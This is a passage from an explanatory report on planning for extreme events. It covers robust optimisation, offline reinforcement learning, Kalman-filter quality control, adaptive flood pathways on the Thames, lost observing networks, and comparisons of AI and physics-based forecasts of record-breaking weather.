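where p is the historical probability of each outcome and q the alternative. If an outcome has never happened, p is zero, and any positive q makes the divergence infinite. A set based on this distance can therefore only reweight outcomes already on record. However large the grower makes the set, the extreme drought keeps a probability of zero. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the field often uses sets with this restriction.

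A planning system can account for droughts worse than any on record by using a Wasserstein set, which contains every probability distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance, or radius, of the recorded one. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Suppose a normal season brings 600 mm of rain, a recorded drought, which has a 5% probability, brings 300 mm, and an extreme drought would bring 100 mm. Turning every recorded drought into an extreme one moves 5% of the probability by 200 mm, which takes 0.05 × 200 = 10 mm of work. A set with a radius of 10 mm therefore includes the distribution in which every drought is extreme.

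This set doesn't produce a more cautious plan. Counting only these three kinds of season, all maize averages 850 under the worst distribution in the set, and all sorghum averages 455. Sorghum would do better only if the radius exceeded about 104 mm. Including an event in the set protects the average against it, but a grower whom one loss of 2,000 would ruin also needs a loss limit.

### What the Wasserstein guarantee assumes

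In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) proved that a robust plan can come with a guarantee. If a planner picks a confidence level 1 − β, say 95%, and sets the radius accordingly, then with at least that confidence the plan's true expected cost is no higher than the worst-case expected cost the planner calculated. This also counters the optimizer's curse, because the planner no longer relies on the most favorable estimate. They also showed that computers can solve many such problems efficiently, which had been in doubt.

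With m uncertain quantities (three or more) and a large enough sample of N observations, the radius is

ε = [ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N)]^(1/m)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent makes the radius shrink very slowly when m is large. With ten uncertain quantities, such as the yields and prices of five crops, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much data.

The proof assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution as the future. Wet and dry years that cluster are not independent, and a changing climate shifts the distribution. The proof also assumes light tails, meaning roughly that the probability of an extreme falls at least exponentially with its size. Daily rainfall and disaster losses often have heavier tails than that. The constants depend on how fast the tail falls, so a planner has to know something about the tail before calculating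 how much protection the plan needs.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend against using the formula's radius in practice because it gives over-cautious plans. They suggest tuning the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping, which test plans on held-out or resampled parts of the data. That is sensible for ordinary variation, but the held-out years come from the same record, so a radius tuned on them will suit events like those in the record and may not suit extremes outside it.

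Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Fang and Cheng (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, measure distance only through the losses of plans the planner could choose. Where a suitable statistical bound exists for those losses, the radius shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, however many quantities are uncertain. Their framework also covers heavy-tailed data and data in which each observation depends on the previous one.

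A set can also be too large. A radius of 10 mm allows a worst-case distribution in which a thousandth of the probability has moved by 10,000 mm, since 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. An engineer designing for the 1,000-year rainfall would then have to plan for an extra ten metres of rain. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) describes how worst-case estimates of extreme tails become far too conservative when the set is too large.

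Another type of set rests on the assumption that the historical distribution is right except for a small share of completely arbitrary outcomes. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, note that this can make the worst-case risk infinite. If 1% of years could bring any loss, every plan's worst-case average loss is infinite and the rule can't rank the plans. They instead find a region that holds most of the data, look for the worst case inside it, and put a separate bound on what lies beyond. This gives finite answers, but for an event beyond the record, the plan relies on that separate bound.

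### Searching for the conditions that break a plan

All these methods need the planner to define the uncertainty set first. Robust decision making instead starts from a proposed plan and works backwards to the conditions under which it would fail. The policy researcher Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method at RAND, an American research organisation. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) argues that relying on predictions can be counter-productive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, RAND recommends the method for "deep uncertainty", where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are.

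Slides by Lempert (2020) set out five steps:

1. Agree on the goals, the available plans and the uncertainties.
2. Simulate each plan in many possible futures.
3. Find the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it doesn't.
4. Compare the trade-offs between plans.
5. Use the results to devise better plans and new futures to test, and repeat.

In the second step, the grower might test planting only maize against 10,000 combinations of drought frequency and maize losses. The plan would fail if it earned less on average than planting only sorghum, assuming sorghum still earns 200 in every drought. If maize loses L per hectare in a drought, the maize plan fails whenever the yearly chance of drought is above 500/(700 + L). That threshold is 38% for a loss of 600 and 18.5% for a loss of 2,000.

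A real study has too many uncertain factors for a simple formula, so an algorithm searches the simulations for simple conditions that cover most of the failures, such as "drought in more than one year in five, with maize losses above 2,000". Practitioners call this scenario discovery. The grower can then ask whether such a future is plausible enough to be worth protecting against, which is often easier than estimating its exact probability. Lempert describes studies that run a model thousands to millions of times, and gives the example of a 2016 transport plan for the Sacramento region, which had to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict greenhouse gas targets.

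The search is good at finding dangerous combinations. For example, a search that included weak wind would have found the shortfall that ERCOT's worst case missed. But people still choose the model and the range of each factor, and a search that went no higher than ERCOT's extreme demand forecast would have missed demand on the scale of 2021. Planners can easily widen the ranges, since simulating another future takes very little computing. But wider ranges reveal more failures, which are expensive to prevent, and the method has no rule for deciding which ones are worth the money.

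### Planners that learn from logged decisions

Some planning systems learn from a log of past decisions and their results, without a separate forecast. Offline reinforcement learning is the main method. The system estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. It improves the estimates by repeatedly applying

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

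where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

The trouble comes from taking the maximum over every possible next action, including ones that nobody in the log took. The system still has estimates for those actions, but the log contains no data to correct them. The optimizer's curse therefore applies at every step, and each update passes the error back to earlier situations. A system that could experiment would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that this is why optimism about untried actions helps systems that can experiment and harms those that can't.

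The usual remedy is pessimism. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, the system subtracts a penalty Γ that is large where the log has little data, and then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

Suppose the log covers 100 seasons of maize, which averaged 920, 100 seasons of sorghum, which averaged 485, and two seasons of sunflowers, which happened to be good years and averaged 1,300. Without a penalty, the system plants sunflowers. If it subtracts a penalty of 1,000/√n from each crop's average, where n is the number of seasons of data for that crop, maize scores 820, sunflowers 593 and sorghum 385, so the system plants maize.

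Without pessimism, a method needs good logged data on every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that it might select. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that a pessimistic method can do about as well as any single policy that the log covers well. The drawback, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges, is that the system avoids poorly covered actions even when they are good, so this grower would never find out if sunflowers were the best crop.

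Recent experiments confirm that pessimism reduces overestimation. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a pessimistic component to an established method, TD3BC, and compared the method's value estimates with the rewards it actually obtained from 1,000 random starting situations. The error fell by 87% to 95% on three tasks with a simulated running robot and by 28% to 42% on three tasks with a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze. However, the robots faced the same simulated physics in the test as in the log.

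In the crop example, maize gets one of the smallest penalties because the log contains 100 seasons of it. If none of those seasons had an extreme drought, the penalty doesn't protect against one. Doubling all the penalties wouldn't help, since maize would still come first. This kind of pessimism guards against unfamiliar actions, but not against unfamiliar weather that makes a familiar action fail. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) has a subtitle to the effect that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount, which is true in the crop example.

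*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also draws a formal link to robust optimisation, showing that common forms of pessimism amount to planning for the worst case within particular uncertainty sets. One form assumes that any action not logged for a given situation leads to a dead end. The paper itself explores planning without such built-in caution.

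### What robustness costs

Critics say that robust plans give up too much in ordinary years to protect against cases that may never occur. The maize example supports this criticism. Compared with planting only maize, the loss limit lowers average income by 18%, minimax regret by 29% and the worst-case rule by 47%.

A traditional robust plan is designed for the case where every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) let the planner choose how many do so. In one example, a planner loads items from a set of 200 under a weight limit, and each item's weight may be up to 10% off. Protecting against all 200 errors at once lowers the value of the load by 5.5%. If the planner protects against only the worst 37 or so, the value falls by 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit is at most 0.57%.

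The 0.57% depends on the errors being independent, so that some items are heavier than expected while others are lighter. On farms, errors are rarely independent. A drought reduces the harvest in every field at once, so a farm whose plan allows for at most 37 of its 200 fields to fail could lose all 200.

In *Robust Crop Planning under Uncertainty*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of robust planning for a village in North China with 54 plots and 41 possible crops. They planned seven years of planting with three methods and calculated each plan's total profit in units of 10,000 yuan.

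| Plan | Expected profit | Worst-case profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores uncertainty | 2,450.5 | 1,820.1 |
| Standard robust plan | 2,180.3 | 2,180.3 |
| Robust plan that models how crops affect each other | 2,390.8 | 2,310.5 |

The standard robust plan gave up 11.0% of expected profit and raised worst-case profit by about 20%. The 11.0% may overstate the loss, because Liu and colleagues may have compared this plan's worst case with the other plan's average. They report one amount as both the robust plan's expected and worst-case profit, even though its yearly profits varied.

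The third plan gave up only 2.4%, partly by rotating cereals with legumes, which restore nitrogen to the soil, and by adding edible fungi. Some of that gain comes from better farming, which would presumably also have raised the profits of a plan that ignored uncertainty. All the worst cases are also mild. Yields vary by only 10% and cash crop prices by 5% in the uncertainty set, so a drought that halved the harvest would be far outside it.

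Robustness was much cheaper in a study of electricity grids. In *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion*, Forghani, Reichenberg and colleagues (2026) planned power plants, storage and transmission lines for Germany and its neighbours, allowing for line failures. Their method simulates when lines fail and how long repairs take, stores the most damaging cases, and adjusts the investments to withstand them. They tested the resulting plan on 1,000 newly simulated years, alongside a plan made without allowing for line failures and one based on a common rule of thumb that requires each region to have more reliable generating capacity than its peak demand.

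When failures were most frequent and repairs slowest, the plan made without considering failures left some demand unmet in 41% of the simulated years. Its worst year had a shortfall of 1,371 gigawatt-hours, or about seven hours of the system's average demand. The rule of thumb cut the worst shortfall to 6 gigawatt-hours but raised average costs by 4.7%. The robust plan cut it to 2 gigawatt-hours and raised average costs by no more than 0.2%. That increase assumes unmet demand is valued at only €1 per kilowatt-hour. Above about €3, the robust plan is the cheapest of the three on average.

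The robust plan cost so little because it mostly changed where equipment went instead of adding more. It put fuel cells, which turn stored hydrogen back into electricity, in all 25 regions, while the plan that ignored failures put them in five. Robustness costs the maize grower far more because there are only two crops to choose from, and the safer one earns half as much in a normal year.

The grid result has weaknesses too. In the simulations, operators know about each year's failures in advance, so they can fill the hydrogen stores before a line goes down. This probably overstates the robust plan's advantage, since the rule-of-thumb plan includes no hydrogen storage. The lines also fail independently of each other and of the weather, and demand and power plants behave as planned, so none of the 1,000 test years contains anything like the Texas freeze. Forghani and colleagues acknowledge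 that these assumptions may understate the risk during extreme weather.

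## The view that planners should observe and revise

Robust planners decide in advance which outcomes a plan must withstand, and the plan can fail when something else happens. A fifth camp argues that planners often don't need to foresee an extreme months ahead if they can see it forming and still have time to act. For example, weather services could forecast the Pacific Northwest heatwave days ahead because they started from measurements of an atmosphere in which it was already developing. A city could use those days to open cooling centres without knowing the heatwave's return period.

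This approach relies on live observation, meaning measurements that reach the planner while the decision can still change.

### Planning again at every step

The standard engineering method is model predictive control, which oil refineries began using in the 1970s. The planner repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Combine the measurement with the model's last forecast to get a better estimate of the state.
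3. Work out the best sequence of actions for the period ahead, such as the next three days.
4. Carry out only the first action, then go back to step 1.

Suppose a reservoir holds 70 units of water, has room for 100, and can safely release up to 20 a day. The operator wants to keep as much water as possible for the summer. The forecast inflow is 20 units on each of the next three days, so the operator plans to release 10 a day and finish with a full reservoir. On the first day, 30 units flow in instead, which leaves 90 in the reservoir after the release. The new forecast is 25 units for the second day and 20 for the third. Under the old plan, the reservoir would need to hold 115 units by the end, 15 more than it can. The operator raises the release to 17.5 on each of the last two days, and the reservoir finishes exactly full.

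Replanning can't always make up for an earlier mistake. With 90 units in store and two days left, the operator can handle at most 50 more. If the new forecast were for 60, no schedule would prevent an overflow, but releasing 20 on the first day instead of 10 would have prevented it. The basic method treats each forecast as certain, so it leaves no margin in case a later forecast is worse. More cautious versions combine replanning with robust optimisation by planning for a range of inflows at every step.

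### Combining a forecast with a measurement

The second step often uses a Kalman filter, which weights the forecast and the measurement by how accurate each usually is. Suppose a model forecasts a wind of 30 metres per second at a coastal station, with an error variance of 4. The station's instrument reports 42, with an error variance of 1. The weight on the measurement is

K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

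and the new estimate is

30 + 0.8 × (42 − 30) = 39.6

The variance of the new estimate is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. One measurement has therefore corrected most of a large forecast error, and the calculation is the same whether or not the station has recorded such a wind before.

The calculation is also the same if the instrument is broken, because an observation's weight does not depend on its value when errors follow a bell curve, as Holm (2014) points out in *Variational Quality Control*. If a fault made the instrument report 420, the formula would give a wind of 342 metres per second. Weather services therefore screen observations first, usually by comparing each one with a short-range forecast. In the example, the gap between forecast and measurement has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.24. The gap of 12 is therefore 5.4 standard deviations. A check that rejects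 gaps larger than 5 standard deviations would discard the correct reading and leave the estimate at 30.

The error could then persist, because the next forecast would start from 30. If the storm kept strengthening, the next correct reading would be even further from the forecast, and the check would reject that too. The mistake is to assume that the forecast is as accurate in a violent storm as on an ordinary day. If the forecast's error variance in such storms were 25, the gap would be only 2.4 standard deviations and the reading would pass.

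### True extremes rejected as errors

ECMWF rejected correct pressure readings when a storm called Martin hit France on 27 December 1999. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, explain that ECMWF's check typically rejected readings more than about 4 hPa away from the short-range forecast. It rejected most of the readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa, although an analysis by hand showed that all the French readings were correct. As a result, ECMWF underestimated the storm's strength and put it in the wrong place.

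ERA-Interim, the reanalysis that preceded ERA5, had the same problem with Martin. A quality check can therefore remove an extreme from the historical record as well as from the day's forecast, and a model trained on that record would learn from a milder storm than the real one. *HadISD* (2012) describes a similar case in a database of weather station reports. Early versions of the database's checks removed true extremes, including many valid pressure readings from a storm in 1987. The developers noticed this by comparing the results with official records of known events, and then retuned the checks.

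Rejecting readings can also harm forecasts for places far from where the readings were taken. In June 2008, several weather models produced exceptionally poor five-day forecasts for Europe. Tavolato and Isaksen trace ECMWF's failure to the rejection of balloon and aircraft readings over North America, most of them only just outside the limits. When they reran the forecast with those readings included, it improved drastically.

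In September 2009 ECMWF adopted a method based on the Huber norm, which gives outlying observations less weight instead of none. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve near the centre and a slower, exponential decline further out. In the wind example, if the exponential decline starts at 1.5 standard deviations, the reading of 42 moves the estimate to 36. If a second station also reports 42, the estimate rises to 40.7, because outliers that agree reinforce each other. The method let ECMWF loosen its rejection limit from about 5 standard deviations to about 15, which still removes absurd readings such as 420.

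When Tavolato and Isaksen reran storm Martin with the new method, the storm became deeper and moved west, which matched the observations well. The improvement was much smaller for Lothar, which had struck a day earlier. The lowest observed pressure was 962.4 hPa, but ERA-Interim had 978.0. The new method lowered this only to 976.9, and a finer grid lowered it to 974.3. Most of the error remained even when the readings were accepted, partly because the model's grid was too coarse for such a compact storm.

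Looser limits also let bad data in. During testing, an isolated Antarctic station reported pressures that were wrong by a nearly constant 18 hPa, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. Each reading had little weight, but the station reported every hour, and within a few days its readings had pulled the estimated pressure about 9 hPa away from the true value. Tavolato and Isaksen noticed the error only because they had another analysis to compare with. They fixed the problem by letting a separate procedure correct larger station biases.

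Developers of AI systems also have to choose how to treat extreme observations. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes a system that rejects satellite brightness temperatures more than 6 standard deviations from the average for a band of latitude, and other observations more than 4 from it. The central pressure of a strong cyclone can be much further than that from the tropical average, so such a limit could discard correct readings. *Global kilometre-scale tropical cyclone inner-core vector winds from sparse scalar CYGNSS observations* (2026) instead reconstructs cyclone winds from satellite data using a Huber function, which limits the influence of values beyond 3 standard deviations without discarding them.

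### How late a decision can change

Even perfect observations cannot help planners revise an irreversible decision. The table shows roughly how long it takes to change some common decisions.

| Latest time to change | Power | Flood defence | Farming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes to hours before | Start fast reserve plants, cut off some customers | Close a barrier | Switch on frost protection |
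| Days before | Start slow plants, postpone maintenance | Move pumps and temporary barriers | Irrigate, harvest early |
| Months before | Weatherproof plants, store fuel | Repair weak embankments | Choose a crop, buy insurance |
| Years or decades before | Build plants and transmission lines | Raise walls, replace a barrier | Plant an orchard, build a reservoir |

Several of the faster measures were in use in England in February 2026. The Environment Agency's *Agencies warn of unsettled weather expected until at least mid-March* (2026) reports that the agency, which manages flood defences there, had sent extra pumps to Somerset, was putting up temporary barriers along the Severn and the Thames, and planned to close the Thames Barrier because of high tides. The agency could take these steps without a forecast months ahead, but only because the pumps had already been bought and the Thames Barrier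 built.

ERCOT's meteorologist gave two weeks' warning before the Texas blackouts, which was enough time to postpone some maintenance but far too little to weatherproof the state's power plants. A grower's choice of crop is even harder to change, because a drought may not be visible until after sowing. Harvest data from a few counties can correct a yield forecast late in the season, but by then the information is more useful to grain buyers and relief agencies than to the grower.

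Planners can keep more options open by paying for measures they can use late, such as seed for replanting, spare pumps and fast-starting power plants. These may look wasteful in an average year, and a planner who assumes the forecast is right would not buy them.

Waiting also involves a trade-off, because forecasts usually improve as an event approaches, but the number of possible responses shrinks. A planner who waits until the severity of a flood is certain may have no time left to move the pumps.

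### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Adaptive pathways let planners use this approach for long-lived investments such as flood barriers, which nobody can rebuild every time a forecast changes. They split one large decision into a series of smaller ones. Planners draw up several possible sequences of works, choose indicators to monitor, and set trigger points at which they must commit to the next step.

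A trigger has to come well before the defences become inadequate. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the Thames Estuary, estimates when an indicator will reach the value at which new works must be ready, then subtracts the time needed to plan and build them. It moves the decision earlier still to allow for uncertainty.

Suppose a wall will be too low after another 40 cm of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 0.8 cm a year, the wall will be high enough for 50 years, so the planner can wait 20 years before deciding. If it rises 1.2 cm a year, the wall will be high enough for only 33 years, so the planner must decide within about three. A 50% faster rise therefore removes most of the waiting time. If the sea rises faster than about 1.33 cm a year, even a replacement started now would be finished too late.

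The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, applies this method to London's tidal defences. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the defences benefit 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. The agency reviews projections of sea-level rise and indicators such as the condition of the defences every five years, and updates the plan every ten. A 2021 review confirmed that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster.

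In response, the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought forward the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also moved the deadline for deciding what should replace or supplement the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The chosen option must be in place by 2070, which leaves 30 years to build it.

One indicator is how often the barrier closes. Brand and Haigh say closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. *London decides to build a new flood dam ahead of schedule*, on the Russian news site 72news.ru, cites an August 2026 *Financial Times* report that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it closes more often than planners expected. The site adds that the barrier has closed more than 220 times since 1983 and that closures may reach 50 a year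 by 2035. The plan allows 30 years between decision and completion, so a replacement in 2060 would need a decision by 2030, and one in 2050 would have needed a decision by 2020.

Planners can gain some time by closing the barrier less often. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* says the agency will eventually stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, to prolong its life. Higher walls upstream would also reduce the number of tides that require a closure.

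Barrier closures are a noisy indicator, though. About 50 of the 220 came in 2013–14, and the rest average about four a year. Planners who reacted to that single winter might have replaced the barrier far too early, while planners who waited for the long-run average to reach 50 a year could be decades late.

Adaptive pathways are also much better suited to trends than to sudden extremes. Sea level rises slowly enough for reviews every five years to keep up, but a record storm surge comes with only days of warning. The walls have to be high enough before the surge forms, so planners still need to estimate the worst surge to expect between reviews.

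### When the observations stop

Live observation can fail when planners need it most. In 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's main weather radar. Floods can wash away river gauges, and power cuts can shut down weather stations. If the worst-hit instruments are the ones that fail, the average of the remaining readings understates the event's severity.

Funding can also stop. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the United States set up 40 years ago, combines crop reports, market data and satellite images to forecast food crises. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) says that it often predicts major crises up to nine months ahead, early enough for aid groups to move food into place. In 2024 its reports helped the American aid agency USAID choose where to drop food in Sudan's Nuba Mountains.

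On 27 January 2025 USAID ordered the contractor that ran FEWS NET to stop work, and the website went offline two days later, according to Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts*. A partner agency put some of the information on another site, but its programme manager said a "large gap" remained. FEWS NET then restarted gradually, with its management moving to the State Department, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*. NPR reports that the suspension lasted six months.

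FEWS NET's reporting lapsed again in 2026, on a smaller scale. It left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of an outlook published on 14 August, although about 6.5 million people in Somalia alone faced acute food insecurity. On 31 August the State Department told NPR that reporting on all three countries would resume in September.

The United Nations leads a similar system, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, but it depends more on the cooperation of governments that may not want to admit to a famine. Michigan Public reported that Sudan's government had stopped cooperating with the UN system the year before FEWS NET's suspension. The harm done by the missing forecasts is hard to estimate because the United States cut food aid at around the same time, and even a perfect warning would have been less useful with less food to send.

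Weather observations have also been cut. In 2025 the US weather agency NOAA suspended balloon launches at Kotzebue in Alaska, Omaha in Nebraska and Rapid City in South Dakota, and reduced them elsewhere, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*. In *Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations Mean Reduced Forecast Skill* (2025), the meteorologist Cliff Mass counted about ten affected sites out of 92 and expected very little effect, because balloons now provide a much smaller share of the data than they once did.

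ECMWF has tested far larger losses. Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of observing system experiments*, withheld one kind of observation at a time over two three-month periods in 2022–23. They ran ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model, AIFS, from the same reduced data. Outside the tropics, removing all data from balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations did the most harm in the northern hemisphere, while removing satellite microwave measurements did the most harm in the southern. In each of these cases, AIFS's five-day forecast was about as good as its forecast for five days and six hours ahead had been with all the data.

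Removing all these instruments reduced forecast skill by only six hours, so losing some balloons at ten American sites probably makes little difference on average. But Bormann and colleagues' scores cover six months of mostly ordinary weather. In June 2008, losing a small share of readings over North America ruined a forecast for Europe, and such a case would barely show in an average over months.

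AIFS usually lost more skill than the physics-based model when data were missing. For high-altitude winds in the tropics, its five-day error grew by at least twice the percentage that the physics-based model's did when any one of three of the four kinds of observation was missing. AIFS still made better forecasts overall because its errors in the lower atmosphere were mostly 10% to 25% smaller to begin with. Bormann and colleagues suggest two reasons for its greater sensitivity. The first is that a more accurate model has fewer errors of its own, so errors in the starting data matter more. The second is that missing observations make the starting data different in character from the data AIFS was trained on.

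The second reason also applies when the input data improves. When ECMWF tested an upgrade that produced more accurate starting data, AIFS at first made significantly worse forecasts. Its developers had to train it further on the new data before its forecasts could benefit. A planner who adds better sensors to a learned system may therefore need to retrain it, and would want an alarm for inputs outside its training range.

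### Forecasting directly from observations

Most AI weather models, including AIFS, start from a complete picture of the atmosphere that a physics-based system builds from observations. Some newer systems skip this stage and forecast directly from the observations. *DAWP* (2025) argues that depending on the physics-based stage causes delays and leaves many observations unused.

ECMWF's GraphDOP is one such system. It trains only on observations, without physical equations or output from physics-based models (*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, 2025). The paper adapts a tool from conventional forecasting to measure how each observation affects GraphDOP's forecast error, which could help operators identify the instruments whose loss would most harm forecasts.

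Another system, Aardvark, converts satellite measurements and other observations into a regular grid of 24 weather variables. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026) used this grid as the starting point for a 23-day forecast, which had lower errors than a forecast started from a sparser set of observations. For some variables, the forecast was also better than GraphDOP's. This is weak evidence, as noted in the paper, because Aardvark's public release includes observations for only one date, which fell within the training period.

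Direct forecasting would remove the comparison with a physics-based forecast, which led to the readings from Martin being rejected. But a network learns from past data how much to trust an unusual reading, so if most such readings were faulty, it could learn to ignore a real extreme. That would be harder to notice than a rejection limit, because there would be no list of discarded observations.

These systems may also depend heavily on their full set of usual instruments. Bormann and colleagues report that when ECMWF withheld observations from a very early version of its direct system, forecast skill fell by up to a hundred times as much as in the physics-based model. A storm that knocked out part of the network could therefore degrade such a forecast far more than it would a conventional one. Developers could train the system with some observations deliberately missing, or retrain it after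 a permanent loss, but Bormann and colleagues say further work is needed to confirm whether either remedy is enough.

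## Do AI weather models forecast record-breaking events worse than physics-based models?

Planners who revise their decisions as an event approaches depend on the forecast for the next few days, especially when the weather is about to break a record. Two large tests from 2026, neither of which covered extreme rain, gave conflicting results on which kind of model to trust for record-breaking weather. In one, a physics-based model beat AI models on record heat, cold and wind, but in the other, newer AI models beat a physics-based ensemble on record heat. Both results can be right because the tests compared different kinds of forecast.

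### A test of single forecasts

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model. The study divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. It counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any in ERA5 for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. Each cell could count twice a day, so a single three-day heatwave covering 1,000 cells could produce 6,000 heat records.

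Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. But for record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The result also held in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, while HRES's errors grew much less. The AI models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too mild, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They also forecast too few records and tended to get the same ones wrong, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

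Some details of the test favoured the AI models. The version of GraphCast used for 2020 had trained on data up to 2019, so some of the "records" may not have been new to it. HRES also beat an operational version that GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year.

In Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026), a Carbon Brief article, study co-author Erich Fischer called the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the study, pointed out in the same article that the three AI models belong to an "older generation". Each produces one forecast, whereas newer models produce many possible outcomes.

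### Why squared error mutes extremes

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue that comparing these older AI models with HRES is unfair because the two kinds of forecast estimate different things. Developers usually train such AI models to minimise the average squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes over predicting an extreme one.

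Suppose a cold front is equally likely to arrive in the morning, leaving a high of 32 °C, or in the evening, after a high of 40 °C. A forecast of 36 °C has a squared error of 16 either way. A forecast of 40 °C has a squared error of either 0 or 64, which averages 32. The model therefore learns to forecast 36 °C, the average of the possible outcomes given the present weather (the conditional mean). If the old record is 38 °C, the model won't forecast a new one, even though the chance of one is 50%. HRES simulates one course of events, so it would forecast a high near 32 °C or near 40 °C.

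Muted forecasts can score worse on record-breaking events even when they contain as much information. Suppose a town's temperatures vary around normal in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 °C. A run of a physics-based model forecasts departures from normal with the same spread and a correlation of 0.9 with the real ones. An AI model with the same information would minimise squared error by forecasting 0.9 times the run's departure. The table gives the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error).

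| Forecast | Error on all days | Error on days 15 °C above normal | Average shortfall on those days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical run | 2.24 °C | 2.65 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 0.9 times the run's departure | 2.18 °C | 3.46 °C | 2.85 °C |
| The same, plus 3 °C every day | 3.71 °C | 1.97 °C | None |

The muted forecast is slightly better overall but much worse on the hottest days. Its forecasts fall further below the actual temperature as the heat increases, and are on average 3.8 °C too low on days 20 °C above normal. The AI models' growing errors in the test therefore don't by themselves show that the models can't extrapolate.

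The last row of the table illustrates the forecaster's dilemma. Adding 3 °C to every forecast gives the best score on the hottest days but the worst score overall. Judging forecasts only on record-hot days therefore favours models that overpredict temperature.

Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and checked their result in other ways. They compared HRES with the operational GraphCast in cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. They also calculated precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down to see how much precision it lost as its recall rose. Shifting the forecasts should cancel most of the effect of muting, because the first two forecasts in the table rank days in the same order. HRES had better precision at the same recall.

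HRES's advantage on records was largest at short lead times, which also suggests that muting isn't the whole explanation. Muting should matter least at short lead times, because the weather is easiest to predict then. If the correlation in the example were 0.98 instead of 0.9, the gap between the first two forecasts on the hottest days would shrink from 0.8 °C to 0.1 °C.

On the other hand, Wessel and colleagues found that HRES also had much smaller errors on heat records than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The ensemble has essentially the same physics as HRES, so a failure to learn physics can't explain the gap, although the ensemble's coarser grid at the time may explain some of it. Wessel and colleagues also cite work by Gneiting and colleagues and by Biegert and colleagues (both 2026), which found that AI forecasts contained more information about extremes than physics-based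 ones after the best possible conversion of single forecasts into probabilities. Muting probably explains a good part of HRES's advantage over the AI models, but it can't easily explain the precision and recall results.

### A test of probabilities

Comparing ensembles avoids the problem, because both kinds of model then forecast probabilities. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), against ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. The forecasts covered heat over land in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead, and all started from ECMWF's operational estimates of the state of the atmosphere. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour, so an unusually warm night could qualify.

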